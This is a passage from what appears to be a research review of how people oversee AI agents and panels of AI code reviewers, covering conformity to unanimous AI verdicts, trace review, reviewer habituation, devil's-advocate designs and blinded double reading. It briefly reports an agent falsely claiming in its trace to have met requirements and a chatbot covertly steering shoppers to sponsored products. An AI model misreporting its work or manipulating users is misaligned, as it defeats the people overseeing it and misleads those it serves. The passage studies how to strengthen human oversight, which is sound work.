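The numbers fit this explanation only partly. When the silent defect came before the visible failure in a round, participants resolved it 39% of the time. If extra alertness had worn off, we would expect the rate to return to roughly that level, not fall to 9%. The 9% figure comes from only six people, so chance may have exaggerated the drop. Participants resolved 40% of all silent defects that followed a visible failure, almost the same as the rate before one. A company therefore shouldn't expect one visible failure to keep its reviewers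 careful for long.

### Is a passing check like an agreeing reviewer?

When code had a silent defect, the agent had presented it as finished and it had passed the checks, so the participant had two apparent signs that it was correct. This resembles two AI reviewers making the same error. One participant recalled running both the test cases and the checks, and said that "when both passed, I assumed the solution was correct."

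The pass was much weaker evidence than that. The checks passed every correct program and every program with a silent defect, so they could only rule out a visible failure. The agent's first attempts were equally divided among these three kinds, so the chance that one was correct was one in three before the checks and one in two after a pass. Participants did not know these proportions, and may reasonably have expected the agent to be right more often. The same logic applies to an AI panel, where a fourth reviewer that can't detect double charges adds no evidence about them, however many other faults it finds.

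But the experiment is only weak evidence about conformity. No participants saw the same silent defects without a passing check, so we can't tell how many defects the pass caused them to miss. The visible failures can't serve as that comparison, because a comment told participants what was wrong. Participants also didn't record their own judgment before seeing the result of the checks, so we can't tell whether any of them changed their answer to match it.

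A check also differs from a reviewer because it runs a fixed set of tests, which participants knew were limited. An AI reviewer that calls the whole change safe makes a much broader claim and can give reasons for it. People might defer to it more than they deferred to the checks, but this experiment can't show whether they would.

### Checking an agent's account of its work

When an agent researches or shops on the web, there may be no automatic checks on its work. The person supervising it has its answer and a trace, a record of its steps that often includes screenshots. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how well people find errors in traces. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology firm, and used Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser.

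In the first study, participants supervised three tasks at once. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. The most common problem, which occurred six times, was that the agent could not find the price of a youth ticket and estimated it. Three participants noticed this, but none of them got the right answer. Another participant said "I'm just gonna trust it" after seeing that the agent was not using the aquarium's official website.

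Participants found the full trace long and repetitive, so the second study tested three kinds of summary. People recognised 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a short text linked to screenshots, and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each format was tested on different tasks, which may explain some of the difference. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process had seemed reasonable, but a sensible plan can still contain a badly executed step.

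The third study compared the standard display with a new interface that linked the requirements and assumptions to the relevant parts of the trace. Each participant judged eight answers, four with each display, and half of the answers were wrong. Accuracy was 72.9% with the standard display and 77.1% with the new one, a difference of just two answers out of 48. The published averages also make it possible to work out where those two answers came from:

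| | Standard display | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers recognised | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Correct answers rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Average time taken to recognise a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when accepting a correct answer (1–7) | 5.05 | 4.71 |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1–7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |

The catch rate did not change, so the small gain in accuracy came entirely from fewer false overrides. The time saved could be due to chance.

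The change in confidence may matter more. With the standard display, people were less sure about the wrong answers they accepted than about the correct ones, so a company could have asked for a second look at low-confidence approvals. With the new interface, that difference disappeared. The averages are rough, with only 11 mistaken approvals per display, but they suggest that a tidier presentation can make low confidence less useful as a warning of mistakes.

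Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues acknowledge that the interface's green check marks may be partly responsible. A requirement received one whenever the agent claimed in its trace to have met it, even if the claim was false. The check marks therefore all repeat one agent's claims, though several in a row look like several confirmations. Reviewers of an AI panel face a similar problem when its members make the same errors.

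### What developers say they do

Interviews can show what people do outside the laboratory, but only what they notice and report. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports on interviews with 17 developers in July and August 2025. All but one used agents several times a week, and twelve worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers.

The developers put a lot of effort into supervision before the agent started. They restricted what it could do, agreed a plan with it and split the work into small pieces. They rarely watched it work, and skimmed its reasoning when they did. They talked most about reviewing the result, and many used shortcuts. They assumed that the agent had followed its plan, treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct, or looked quickly through the output for anything odd. When they did not know a technology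 well, they tended to trust the agent. Practice varied with the stakes. One developer read and approved every line for serious work, and another let agents "run wild" on prototypes.

One developer described giving two different agents the same prompt and comparing their answers, which is very close to consulting an AI panel. "If both are showing similar things, I have higher confidence," the developer said. This is informational conformity, or at least the reasoning behind it, in ordinary work. The strategy is sound as long as the agents don't make the same error. A single interview can't show how common the strategy is, or whether the developer would drop a correct objection because two agents agreed.

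Developers' stated standards can be stricter than these shortcuts. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners and found that most said they initially trusted AI-written changes less than human-written ones. They also gave independent reasoning more weight than tests or explanations when deciding whether to approve a change. The two studies questioned different people, so they don't necessarily conflict. However, the survey measured what people reported, not what they did, and Skitka's flight experiments showed that people can doubt a machine and still rely on it.

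### When agents produce more than people can review

Careful review takes time, and agents can create work for reviewers much faster than people can. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, call the result oversight saturation. In their account, repeated approval requests wear down a reviewer's attention until approving becomes a reflex. Reviewers may then disengage and eventually lose the skills they need to judge the work. This can go unnoticed for a long time before a serious failure gets through. The report bases its framework on earlier research and has no new measurements, so it doesn't show how often saturation happens.

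Participants in the coding experiment spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they recognised the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Five hours of reviewing would cover roughly 27 changes at the slower pace or 51 at the faster one. A team whose agents doubled their output could keep up by reviewing at the faster pace, and its records would show only that productivity had risen. The comparison overstates how much extra review time helps, because participants spent some of the extra minutes repairing the defects.

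Xu, Medappa and Tunc (2026), in *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?*, found that AI reviewers can add to human reviewers' workload. They studied projects on GitHub, a website where developers share code and propose changes to it through pull requests. In 2025, GitHub introduced an AI reviewer that comments on pull requests, while a human maintainer still decides whether to accept them. Projects that adopted it received more pull requests at first, which gave maintainers more work. Later, people submitted fewer pull requests, but the increase from bots continued. Maintainers accepted pull requests from people faster than before and took longer over those from bots. Most of these bots followed fixed rules, and AI agents produced only 1.7% of the pull requests, so the effect on reviews of agents' work could be different.

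#### Do reviewers get used to approving?

In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of declining attention in 11,429 reviews of agents' pull requests by 400 reviewers, each of whom had done at least ten. On average, the reviewers approved 27.9% of pull requests in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the last tenth. Their comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review over the same span, and they asked for changes half as often. Approvals of human-written changes in the same projects fell from 38% in January 2025 to 29% in June, so the reviewers had not become more lenient in general.

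Yu and colleagues think habituation explains this better than justified trust, because reviewers who had learned to trust good agents would still inspect the code as closely and comment on it as much. This argument is weak because a reviewer who approves a change usually has less to comment on than one who objects, so comments would fall as approvals rose even if everyone read just as carefully. The agents may also have improved, and the study didn't directly measure the quality of their code. The median delay before a review also rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, which could mean a backlog was growing but doesn't show how long anyone spent reading.

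Other evidence suggests that people pay the least attention where agents do the most work. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports how often someone other than the author formally reviewed changes to open-source AI research projects. For changes without signs of AI use, the rate stayed at about 80%. The rate for AI-written changes was typically eight percentage points lower, but this gap disappeared when each contributor counted equally, which suggests that prolific contributors caused it. Among contributors the paper calls fleet operators, the rate dropped below 30%. Human comments per thousand lines also declined.

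Reviewing AI-written code can take people longer than reviewing human-written code. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review when the code was AI-written. The extra rounds may mean that reviewers were finding problems, but they leave reviewers less time for everything else.

### AI reviewers alongside human ones

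The programmer in the payment example sees the AI verdicts before deciding. Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues (2026) write in *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* that a similar arrangement is increasingly common, in which automated tools act as co-reviewers and must sign off before or alongside a person.

An experiment with professional developers shows how a single AI review can change what people look at. Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, planted 48 problems in 12 small programs. Each of 29 developers reviewed three programs: one from scratch, one starting from a GPT-4 review they could edit, and one starting from a supposed AI review that listed every planted problem.

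GPT-4's reviews identified 42% of the planted problems on average. Developers who started from these reviews found a median of 50%, the same as when they worked alone, and did not save time. They kept most of the AI's comments and added few important findings of their own. In total, they commented on 371 different lines of code when they started from GPT-4's reviews, compared with 484 when they worked alone.

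This looks more like a shift of attention than deference to a verdict, because the AI pointed out problems and did not approve anything. Developers seem to have treated the places it did not mention as if it had approved them. GPT-4 is now an old model, and a newer one would probably find more of the problems, but the shift in attention could still matter for any it missed. If several AI reviewers overlooked the same line, that line might look even safer. Tufano's experiment had only one AI reviewer, so it can't show whether this happens.

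Developers may nevertheless like to start with an AI review. In a field experiment at the Swedish company WirelessCar, described in *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025), they generally preferred this to asking the AI for help when they wanted it. AI reviews also prompt useful changes. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) cites an industrial study of 4,335 pull requests in which developers acted on many of the automated comments, though they also reported faulty and irrelevant ones, and the pull requests took longer to close. But acting on an AI's objections, or dismissing them, is different from overruling its approval. A developer who ignores a false alarm is moving towards approving the change, so data on rejected comments can't show how often developers catch faults in changes the AI approved.

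#### How often several AI systems review the same change

Agents' work often has no recorded human review. In projects that received pull requests from both agents and people, *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found recorded reviews for 71% of the agents' pull requests. Of those, 58% had reviews only from AI, 34% from both people and AI, and 8% only from people. So people left a recorded review on about 30% of all the agents' pull requests, though other people may have read the code without commenting. About a quarter of people's comments were instructions to an agent.

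In early 2026, it was still rare for more than one AI product to review the same change to public code. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026), in *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, identified 2.8 million pull requests written by agents between January 2024 and April 2026, of which 248,641 had at least one AI review. In 84% of these, the product that wrote the code also reviewed it. Only 4,773 had reviews from both the product that wrote the code and a different one. Including those reviewed by several outside products, at most about 6,800 (2.7%) were reviewed by more than one AI product. The true number could be higher, since the researchers could count only reviews with an identifiable signature. Private companies may also work differently.

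These records can't show how often people object to a change that several AI systems have passed. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb collected only the AI reviews, not the human reviewers' decisions. The habituation data include the human decisions but don't record whether the approved code later proved faulty. Measuring in the field how often people catch faulty changes would require the AI verdicts, the human decision and the later history of each change.

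No study of people supervising agents appears to have isolated the effect of the number of agreeing agents. This effect would be hard to isolate from field data alone, even if someone linked all three kinds of record, because teams may request extra AI reviews for their riskiest changes. People might then object more often to changes with four passing reviews than to changes with one, even if each additional passing review made them more willing to approve. Randomly varying how many AI verdicts people see would avoid this problem, as it does in the laboratory.

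## Ways of presenting AI verdicts that protect independent judgment

Redesigning a review screen can't stop AI systems from making the same mistake, but it may make the reviewer more likely to notice the mistake and stand by an objection. Most of the evidence comes from people who worked with one AI system, so it often can't show how well a design would work against a unanimous panel:

| Change to the screen | Tested with people using AI? | Tested on unanimous errors? |
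|---|---|---|
| Record the reviewer's judgment first | Yes | Used, but not compared with showing verdicts first |
| Assign an AI to object | Yes | No |
| Show where the verdicts come from | No, only proposed | No |
| Hide the agreement | Yes | Yes, in one experiment with three assessments by one model |
| Require a pause or a reason | Yes | No |

### Judging before seeing any verdict

A programmer who must record a judgment before seeing the AI panel's verdicts has to read the code, and the AI comments can't influence which lines get attention. In Tufano's experiment, developers who started from an AI review commented on fewer lines than when they worked alone.

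Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this approach alongside two others. Their 199 online participants picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates in pictures of meals and chose a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI made suggestions that were wrong for a quarter of the meals. Some participants saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others used a cognitive forcing function, a design feature meant to make people think before they accept a suggestion. These participants either decided first and could then revise their answer, waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, or had to click to see it.

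When the AI was wrong, the forcing functions recovered just under half of the accuracy that its suggestions had cost:

| Meals on which the AI was wrong | Picked the right ingredient to replace | Picked the AI's wrong ingredient |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 49% | – |
| Suggestion shown immediately | 8% | 64% |
| With a forcing function | 27% | 48% |

The three forcing functions did not differ significantly, so there is no sign that deciding first works better than a short wait. However, Buçinca and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people made better decisions when they saw the AI's recommendation after deciding for themselves.

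Across all meals, participants picked the correct ingredient about as often with a forcing function (57%) as without one (56%). These averages imply that forcing functions lowered accuracy from about 72% to 67% on the meals where the AI was right. That loss was much smaller than the gain on the meals where the AI was wrong, but the AI was right three times as often as it was wrong, so the two effects nearly cancelled out.

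Reviewers may abandon a judgment even after recording it. Everyone in Tsuchiya and Baba's experiment answered before seeing any advice, yet participants gave up most of their correct answers when all three advisers were wrong. No group saw the advice first, so the experiment can't show whether people would have done even worse that way. Writing down an answer helped Deutsch and Gerard's students resist the group, but they were judging lines and could look again and see that they were right.

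The record is useful even when the reviewer gives way. The company can tell from it that the programmer suspected a double charge and dropped the objection after seeing the verdicts, which an approval alone would not show.

#### What forensic science adds

Some forensic scientists follow a stricter version of this procedure, called linear sequential unmasking. A fingerprint examiner studies the print from the crime scene and records its features before seeing the suspect's print. Otherwise, the examiner may find matching features in a smudged print because the suspect's print suggested where to look. According to *Cognitive and human factors in legal layperson decision making*, the procedure also limits how far examiners can change their analysis afterwards, and they should document any changes. *Biased and Biasing* reports that the FBI put more emphasis on analysing the crime scene print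 first after it wrongly identified a man named Mayfield, and that an official inquiry found circular reasoning in the error.

An expanded version sets the order in which experts see all the relevant information. As *Evaluating the validity of testimony* explains, they start with whatever is least biasing, most objective and most relevant. In code review, that would mean reviewers see the code and its requirements first and the AI verdicts last.

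Other people's conclusions can sway forensic experts. *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions* describes fingerprint examiners who tended to abandon their own matches after learning that an earlier evaluation had made an erroneous match. It also cites a review that found confirmation bias in 29 studies across 14 forensic disciplines. These findings are a good reason to control the order in which examiners receive information, but they don't show how many errors sequential unmasking prevents.

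The restriction on later changes could be the most useful part for AI oversight, because it addresses the weakness in Tsuchiya and Baba's design, which let participants switch without giving a reason. A programmer who had written "a repeated request may charge the customer again" could be required to say what resolved that concern before withdrawing it. Nobody appears to have tested this with an AI panel. It would not help with faults the reviewer never noticed, and it takes time, since the reviewer must examine the work properly before getting any help.

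### Showing or creating dissent

A single ally made it much easier for Asch's students to resist the majority, and people also kept more of their correct answers when one AI adviser dissented. Tsuchiya and Baba therefore suggest highlighting minority views to make users reflect. This is a sensible way to present a divided panel, but when all the advisers make the same error, there is no minority view to highlight, and a company has to create the dissent itself.

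The traditional method is to appoint a devil's advocate, someone whose task is to argue against the prevailing view. Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, compared this with a person who really disagreed. Real dissent did better than all three versions of the devil's advocate they tried, measured by the quantity and quality of the solutions people came up with. They also report that, in an earlier study, a devil's advocate mainly led people to think of more support for their original view.

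The advantage of real dissent over role-played dissent may not come from better arguments. Spirituality & Health's *how to make the best decisions* (2018) describes an experiment in which participants favoured low compensation in a case and one supposed group member argued for more. The arguments were identical, but some participants believed that the dissenter meant them and others that the experimenter had asked for them. In the Behavioral Scientist interview *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth says that someone who really disagrees stimulates your own thinking, and that you can't properly argue with a person who is pretending.

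The majority verdict of Kohli's panel was right much less often when any judge dissented, so a real dissent was a useful warning. But an AI instructed to object to every verdict will do so whether the verdict is right or wrong, so only the content of its objection can help the reviewer.

#### A language model as devil's advocate

People asked to play devil's advocate often argue badly for views they don't hold, as *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (2026) notes, and the role can strain relationships. Giving the role to a language model avoids that strain and may produce better arguments. In *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate*, Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2024) tested a devil's advocate based on GPT-3.5 with 350 people in 120 groups. As in their earlier experiment, the groups used an AI's predictions to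 help them judge whether defendants would reoffend. Each person made a prediction alone before seeing the AI's and discussing the case.

The devil's advocate challenged either the AI's recommendation or the group's initial majority. It either posted three short criticisms at the start or joined the discussion and replied to people who defended the view it was challenging. Of the four combinations, only joining the discussion to challenge the AI produced a statistically significant improvement in accuracy over groups without a devil's advocate. The improvement was small and only just significant (p = 0.047), and with four designs and several outcomes, it could easily be a chance result.

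None of the four designs significantly reduced how often groups followed the AI when it was wrong, which is the result that matters most for oversight. The AI was worst at judging a type of defendant the researchers had left out of its training data, but most of the improvement was in other cases.

The version of the devil's advocate that improved accuracy also made the experience less pleasant. Groups that used it wrote about 200 more words, rated their own performance lowest and found their teammates' information less useful than groups with no devil's advocate did. Reviewers might therefore ask a company to remove the most effective version. When the devil's advocate repeated itself, people decided to ignore it.

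Later work is similarly mixed. In *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025), a language model played devil's advocate in groups whose members had unequal power. One junior member felt less isolated because "It wasn't just me who had a different opinion", but another thought it wasn't worth the effort if the decision stayed the same. *Dissenting Explanations* (2023) reports that showing people an argument against an AI's prediction reduced their overreliance on the AI when they judged whether reviews were deceptive. This result comes from a single task, with examples that were hard for the AI.

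#### When routine dissent stops helping

A devil's advocate that challenges every approval will usually be wrong. If the panel approves 1,000 changes and 20 are faulty, the advocate will object to 980 sound ones. Reviewers would soon learn to dismiss its objections, much as people stop noticing repeated security warnings. Dissent can also mislead people who do pay attention. In the film-review experiment by Lu and colleagues, a second opinion that contradicted the AI made people less likely to follow the AI, whether the AI was right or wrong.

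A company could reduce both problems by using a devil's advocate only for high-stakes changes and requiring objections that reviewers can check. *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026) tells a model to challenge a group's choice of job applicant in at most 75 words and without inventing facts about the candidates. For code, the devil's advocate could supply a short test that fails if its objection is right. A test such as "Send the same request twice and count the charges" is useful even if the system objects to everything, because the result doesn't depend on why it objected.

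### Showing where the verdicts come from

A reviewer who knew that five systems had relied on the same document might give their agreement less weight. *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction*, by Soohwan Lee and Kyungho Lee, proposes showing whether agents share tools, memory or sources, and marking where they reuse the same evidence. It also suggests a short record of why an agent changed its position, and a rule that agents can't change position just because other agents disagree. The paper does not test any of these ideas.

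Related research suggests that people may not use provenance cues, though the case for them is reasonable. Many of Enke and Zimmermann's participants failed to correct for overlapping reports. Labels can also fail in other ways. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) describes a shopping experiment in which a chatbot promoted sponsored products. Fewer than one in four people noticed that it was steering them, and adding a "Sponsored" label did not significantly reduce its influence. In another experiment the paper cites, people who noticed the steering often chose the promoted product anyway.

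Some provenance cues could even make the problem worse. A screen that listed five companies' logos would look like evidence of independence, although models from different companies share many errors. Three pieces of information would be more useful:

- how often the panel's unanimous verdicts have been wrong on cases with known answers
- what each system concluded before it saw any other system's answer
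- which claims rest on a shared document that no system checked by other means

Reporting how often the agents are wrong when they all agree accounts for their overlap, so the reviewer doesn't have to estimate how much it matters. "When all five agree, they are wrong about one time in eleven" is much easier to use than a list of model families. But the error rate must be measured on similar work, and collecting enough cases takes effort. An average can also make the reviewer too confident in the verdict on an unusual case.

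### Hiding the tally and showing the evidence

The best evidence for hiding how many systems passed or rejected the work comes from the car-price experiment by Mishra and colleagues. People who couldn't see that the AI's assessments agreed caught more of its errors but also rejected more of its correct advice.

If that experiment's rates applied to 1,000 changes of which 20 were faulty, hiding the agreement would catch 2.5 more faults and block about 90 more sound changes. Hiding the agreement would be worthwhile only if missing a fault did more than 36 times as much harm as blocking a sound change. Reviewers who are better than those participants at telling right verdicts from wrong ones might block far fewer sound changes for each extra fault they catch.

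Scores from a machine can also change how people see evidence. In *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, participants thought a face looked more like the criminal's if software had supposedly given it a high similarity score, although the scores were random. In that task, 74% of participants identified one of the people pictured as the criminal, even though all of them were presumably innocent.

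Hiding random scores loses nothing, but hiding a real tally withholds information. Forensic scientists similarly disagree about whether to give examiners details of the wider case. *Science, evidence, law, and justice* explains that some crime laboratories withhold these details, while critics argue that context makes decisions more accurate. It also describes Bill Thompson's analysis, which found that the risk of convicting an innocent person can rise markedly when irrelevant information makes examiners more willing to declare a match.

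A reasonable compromise is to tell reviewers how many systems agreed only after they have judged the evidence. This gives them a chance to find evidence that can help them resist the pressure to conform, though it doesn't remove that pressure.

#### What counts as evidence

Written reasons are not enough, because a wrong verdict can come with persuasive ones. In research that Poonsiriwong and colleagues summarise, explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than doing the task unaided. This may be why full explanations worked well in *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*. Its participants looked for the shortest path through a network or corrected spelling and grammar, and answers to both tasks are easy to check once someone points them out. Partial explanations, meant to make people think for themselves, reduced overreliance compared with no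 explanation, but less than full ones did. So a company should be cautious about withholding evidence to make reviewers work harder.

In the meal experiment, the AI's errors came from failing to recognise the ingredient with the most carbohydrates. Its explanation gave accurate-looking figures for replacing a different ingredient, and participants could find the mistake only by comparing the AI's ingredient list with the picture. When an AI panel misses a fault, its comments will similarly give overseers little information about it. The screen therefore needs to show what the panel did not check, for example "No system tested repeated requests."

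A screen can also omit the verdicts. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes an "implicit answer" format, in which advice points towards an answer without stating it, so the user has to work it out. An AI reviewer could report that the bank's documentation says repeated requests are ignored, but leave out the word "pass". A hurried reviewer may still infer a pass if the AI reports no problems.

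### Requiring a pause or a reason

Forcing functions come from medicine and aviation, where they include checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" (*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, 2026). A pause is the simplest version to add to a review screen. In the meal experiment, participants waited 30 seconds for the AI's suggestion. The same wait would add 25 minutes to a day with 50 reviews. That is worthwhile if the reviewer uses the time to read the code, but the pause can't ensure this. A delay after the verdicts appear might also work less well than one before, because the reviewer has already seen them.

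Participants rated the forcing functions somewhat more complex than immediate suggestions (an average of 2.95 versus 2.64 out of 5), but did not clearly like them less overall. However, when the AI was wrong, people tended to perform best with the designs they liked and trusted least, so satisfaction surveys are a poor way to choose between designs.

Buçinca and colleagues also found that the benefits went mostly to people who enjoy demanding thinking. This is true for the complete task, which included choosing the best replacement, but both groups improved at the simpler step of spotting the right ingredient when the AI was wrong. Accuracy on that step rose from 8% to 29% among people who enjoy demanding thinking and from 9% to 26% among the rest. A forcing function may therefore help most reviewers notice a fault, even if only some find the right solution.

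Later tests have been less encouraging. Poonsiriwong and colleagues had 150 people plan a trip and prepare a work presentation with a chatbot that tried to steer their choices. In some groups, a separate AI monitored the conversation. Without the monitor, people followed the steered recommendations 71.7% of the time. When the monitor warned them at the moment of manipulation, the rate fell to 53.7%. When it also required a written reply, the rate was 63.0%, not significantly different from either of the other rates. There is no sign that the written reply helped, but with only 30 people in each group, the result doesn't prove that it did harm.

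The same paper summarises a 2026 experiment by Vejandla and colleagues in which 373 people judged whether psychiatric patients might become violent. Three forcing functions failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations on their judgments. A forcing function gives people a chance to think, which may not help if they have no good way to tell whether the AI is right.

If a company requires reasons, it should ask for them whether the reviewer approves or blocks a change. In the experiment by Beck and colleagues, people objected less often when objecting took extra work, so requiring a reason only for approvals could produce more false alarms. The reason should also be specific to the change. A general prompt such as "Verify" made no detectable difference in Skitka's flight simulator, and reviewers could paste the same sentence into a general comment box every time.

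### A review screen for a five-AI panel

A single screen can combine these ideas. In this example, five AI systems have approved the change to the payment software. All five relied on documentation that wrongly states the bank ignores repeated requests.

| Step | What appears | What the reviewer does | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The code and its requirements, with no AI comments | Records a judgment, a confidence rating and the most serious concern | The panel can't steer the first reading, and the company can see what the reviewer noticed alone |
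| 2 | One list of what the panel checked and how, without names, verdicts or counts, with unchecked requirements at the top | Opens the evidence and runs missing tests | Five similar comments don't look like five findings, and gaps become visible |
| 3 | The best case for approving and the best case for blocking, each with a test | Runs the tests that seem relevant, then updates the judgment | The reviewer sees an objection even when the panel is unanimous |
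| 4 | Each system's verdict before and after it saw the others, their shared sources, and the panel's record when unanimous | Compares this with the updated judgment | The reviewer gets the information in the tally, and a realistic idea of its value |
| 5 | Buttons to approve or block, with the original concern beside them | Gives a short reason and marks the concern as resolved or still open | Both decisions take the same effort, and a concern can't disappear unnoticed |

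A separate AI writes both arguments in step 3, and the screen shows that it was instructed to do so. The AI always argues both sides because arguing only against the panel's verdict would reveal that verdict.

Suppose the programmer writes in step 1 that a repeated request might charge the customer twice. In step 2, the list shows that the panel read the bank's documentation on repeated requests but ran no test. The programmer sends the same request twice to the bank's test system and sees two charges. When the five passes appear in step 4, the programmer already has evidence that none of the systems had, and good reason to block the release. A programmer who noticed nothing in step 1 could still find the fault, because the list shows that no system tested repeated requests.

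If the programmer can't run the test, they may approve the change because the panel is usually right, and mark the concern as still open. That could be reasonable, but the record would show that the programmer deferred to the panel without settling the question. If customers later report double charges, the company would know that the programmer had suspected the fault.

Nobody has tested this combination, and its parts could interfere with each other. Five steps may be so tedious that reviewers click through them, and the arguments in step 3 could make reviewers suspect faults in sound code. The full sequence would make most sense for changes where missing a fault would be very harmful. For routine work, steps 1 and 5 alone would record the reviewer's first judgment and show whether it changed.

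## Ways of organising and testing human review

A review screen affects only the person looking at it. The company also chooses how many people review a change, whether a single reviewer can block it, what consequences they face for objecting, and how to test whether they catch faults.

### Two reviewers who work separately

Breast screening provides some of the best evidence on what a second reviewer adds. In many European programmes, two specialists, called readers, examine each woman's mammograms and decide whether to recall her for more tests. Coolen, Voogd and colleagues (2018), in *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading*, studied 99,013 mammograms for which the second reader did not know the first reader's decision. The first readers' recalls led to 616 cancer diagnoses. The second readers recalled another 612 women, of whom 82 had cancer. The second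 independent reading therefore found 13% more cancers and caused 530 more false alarms, about six for each extra cancer.

Some screening centres let the second reader see the first reader's decision. Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues (2021), in *Optimising breast cancer screening reading*, compared the two arrangements using records of 1.1 million women in England. The table gives the estimated chance that the second reader recalled a woman attending her first screening:

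| | Second reader could see the first decision | Second reader could not see it |
|---|---|---|
| First reader recalled her | 74.7% | 69.8% |
| First reader did not recall her | 2.32% | 2.33% |

Second readers seem to have followed some of their colleagues' alarms, but not their all-clears. A unanimous pass resembles an all-clear, so this is a mildly encouraging sign that reviewers would not simply follow one. However, first readers cleared about 95% of women, so an all-clear may have given the second reader little information. A pass from four AI systems might influence a reviewer more.

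In this comparison, hiding the first decision made no clear difference to the number of cancers found, although a slightly higher share of the women recalled had cancer (22.1% compared with 20.6%). Centres chose their own arrangement, so other differences between them may explain this. An earlier Dutch study, which Cooper and colleagues summarise, found a larger benefit, with 83% of cancers caught when second readers worked blind and 76% when they did not. The Dutch programme recalled every woman on whom the readers disagreed, whereas the English centres sent disagreements to a third reader or a group. The benefit of blinding may therefore depend on how disagreements are handled.

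De Vries, Staff and colleagues (2023), in *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening*, found that second readers agreed more often with first readers who had more experience than they did. The second readers, who worked in a Scottish service, could choose whether to look at the first opinion. Pairs that agreed more did not find detectably fewer cancers, but the study had only 11 readers and no record of who had looked. A company could keep seniority from influencing the second reviewer by hiding both the first reviewer's decision and their name.

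Reviewers can also work without seeing the AI's answer. In *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, two radiologists read each mammogram independently, without the AI's result. If either found the mammogram suspicious, or if the AI gave its highest risk score, the case went to a meeting where the radiologists could see what the AI had found. A low AI score could not reassure them before the meeting because they had not seen it. In code review, two programmers could each record a judgment before the panel's objections are added to theirs.

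### When a second reviewer adds little

Suppose that each of two programmers catches 60% of the panel's unanimous errors. If their misses are independent, together they catch 84%. If their misses are correlated, the formula for false agreement between two AI systems also applies to them. With a correlation of 0.5 they catch 72% together, and with a correlation of 1 they catch 60%, the same as either would alone.

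Showing both programmers the same AI verdicts first could easily create such a correlation, because the comments would direct them to the same lines and the four passes would give them the same reason to stop looking.

People may also put in less effort when they share a task. *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) describes two experiments in which participants cross-checked an automated system either alone or with a partner. People with a partner checked less and found 25% fewer failures than people working alone, and the pair did no better than one person. When partners expected feedback on their individual performance, each monitored about as well as someone working alone, and pairs did better than one person. Reduced effort may help explain why two-person flight crews did no better than individuals in Skitka's simulator. A company with two reviewers should therefore track what each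 of them catches.

A second reviewer who sees the first review may also be better at rejecting its objections than at finding what it missed. Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, had four radiologists review mammograms that an AI or a colleague had already marked. The published totals show how often they changed the first reading of a breast:

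| First reading | Second readers corrected it | Second readers left it wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Missed a cancer | 20 of 52 (38%) | 32 of 52 |
| Raised a false alarm | 193 of 394 (49%) | 201 of 394 |

The second readers also dismissed 13 of 316 correct detections. Their odds of correcting an error were about twice as high when the error was an AI's rather than a colleague's, mainly because they removed more of the AI's false alarms. When AI agents unanimously pass something, the reviewer has no marks to remove, so that case is more like the missed cancers. No group read the mammograms without a first reading, so the experiment can't show how many of the 52 the radiologists would have found by themselves.

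Showing the AI's findings to everyone can still improve results overall. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (Sossavi, Roy and Molière, 2026), a review of 13 studies, includes a Spanish programme in which both readers could see the AI's marks. The programme detected 9.0 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.8 before. The AI presumably pointed out cancers that readers would have missed, but this does not show that the second reader could catch the cancers the AI missed.

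### Whether one objection can stop a release

Once two people have reviewed a change, the company needs a rule for disagreements. Suppose that each reviewer catches 60% of faults and wrongly objects to 4% of sound changes, and that they make mistakes independently. Out of 1,000 changes that the panel has passed, 20 are faulty:

| Rule | Faults stopped, out of 20 | Sound changes blocked, out of 980 |
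|---|---|---|
| One reviewer decides | 12 | 39 |
| Either of two reviewers can block | 17 | 77 |
| Both reviewers must object | 7 | 2 |
| A third reviewer settles disagreements | 13 | 5 |

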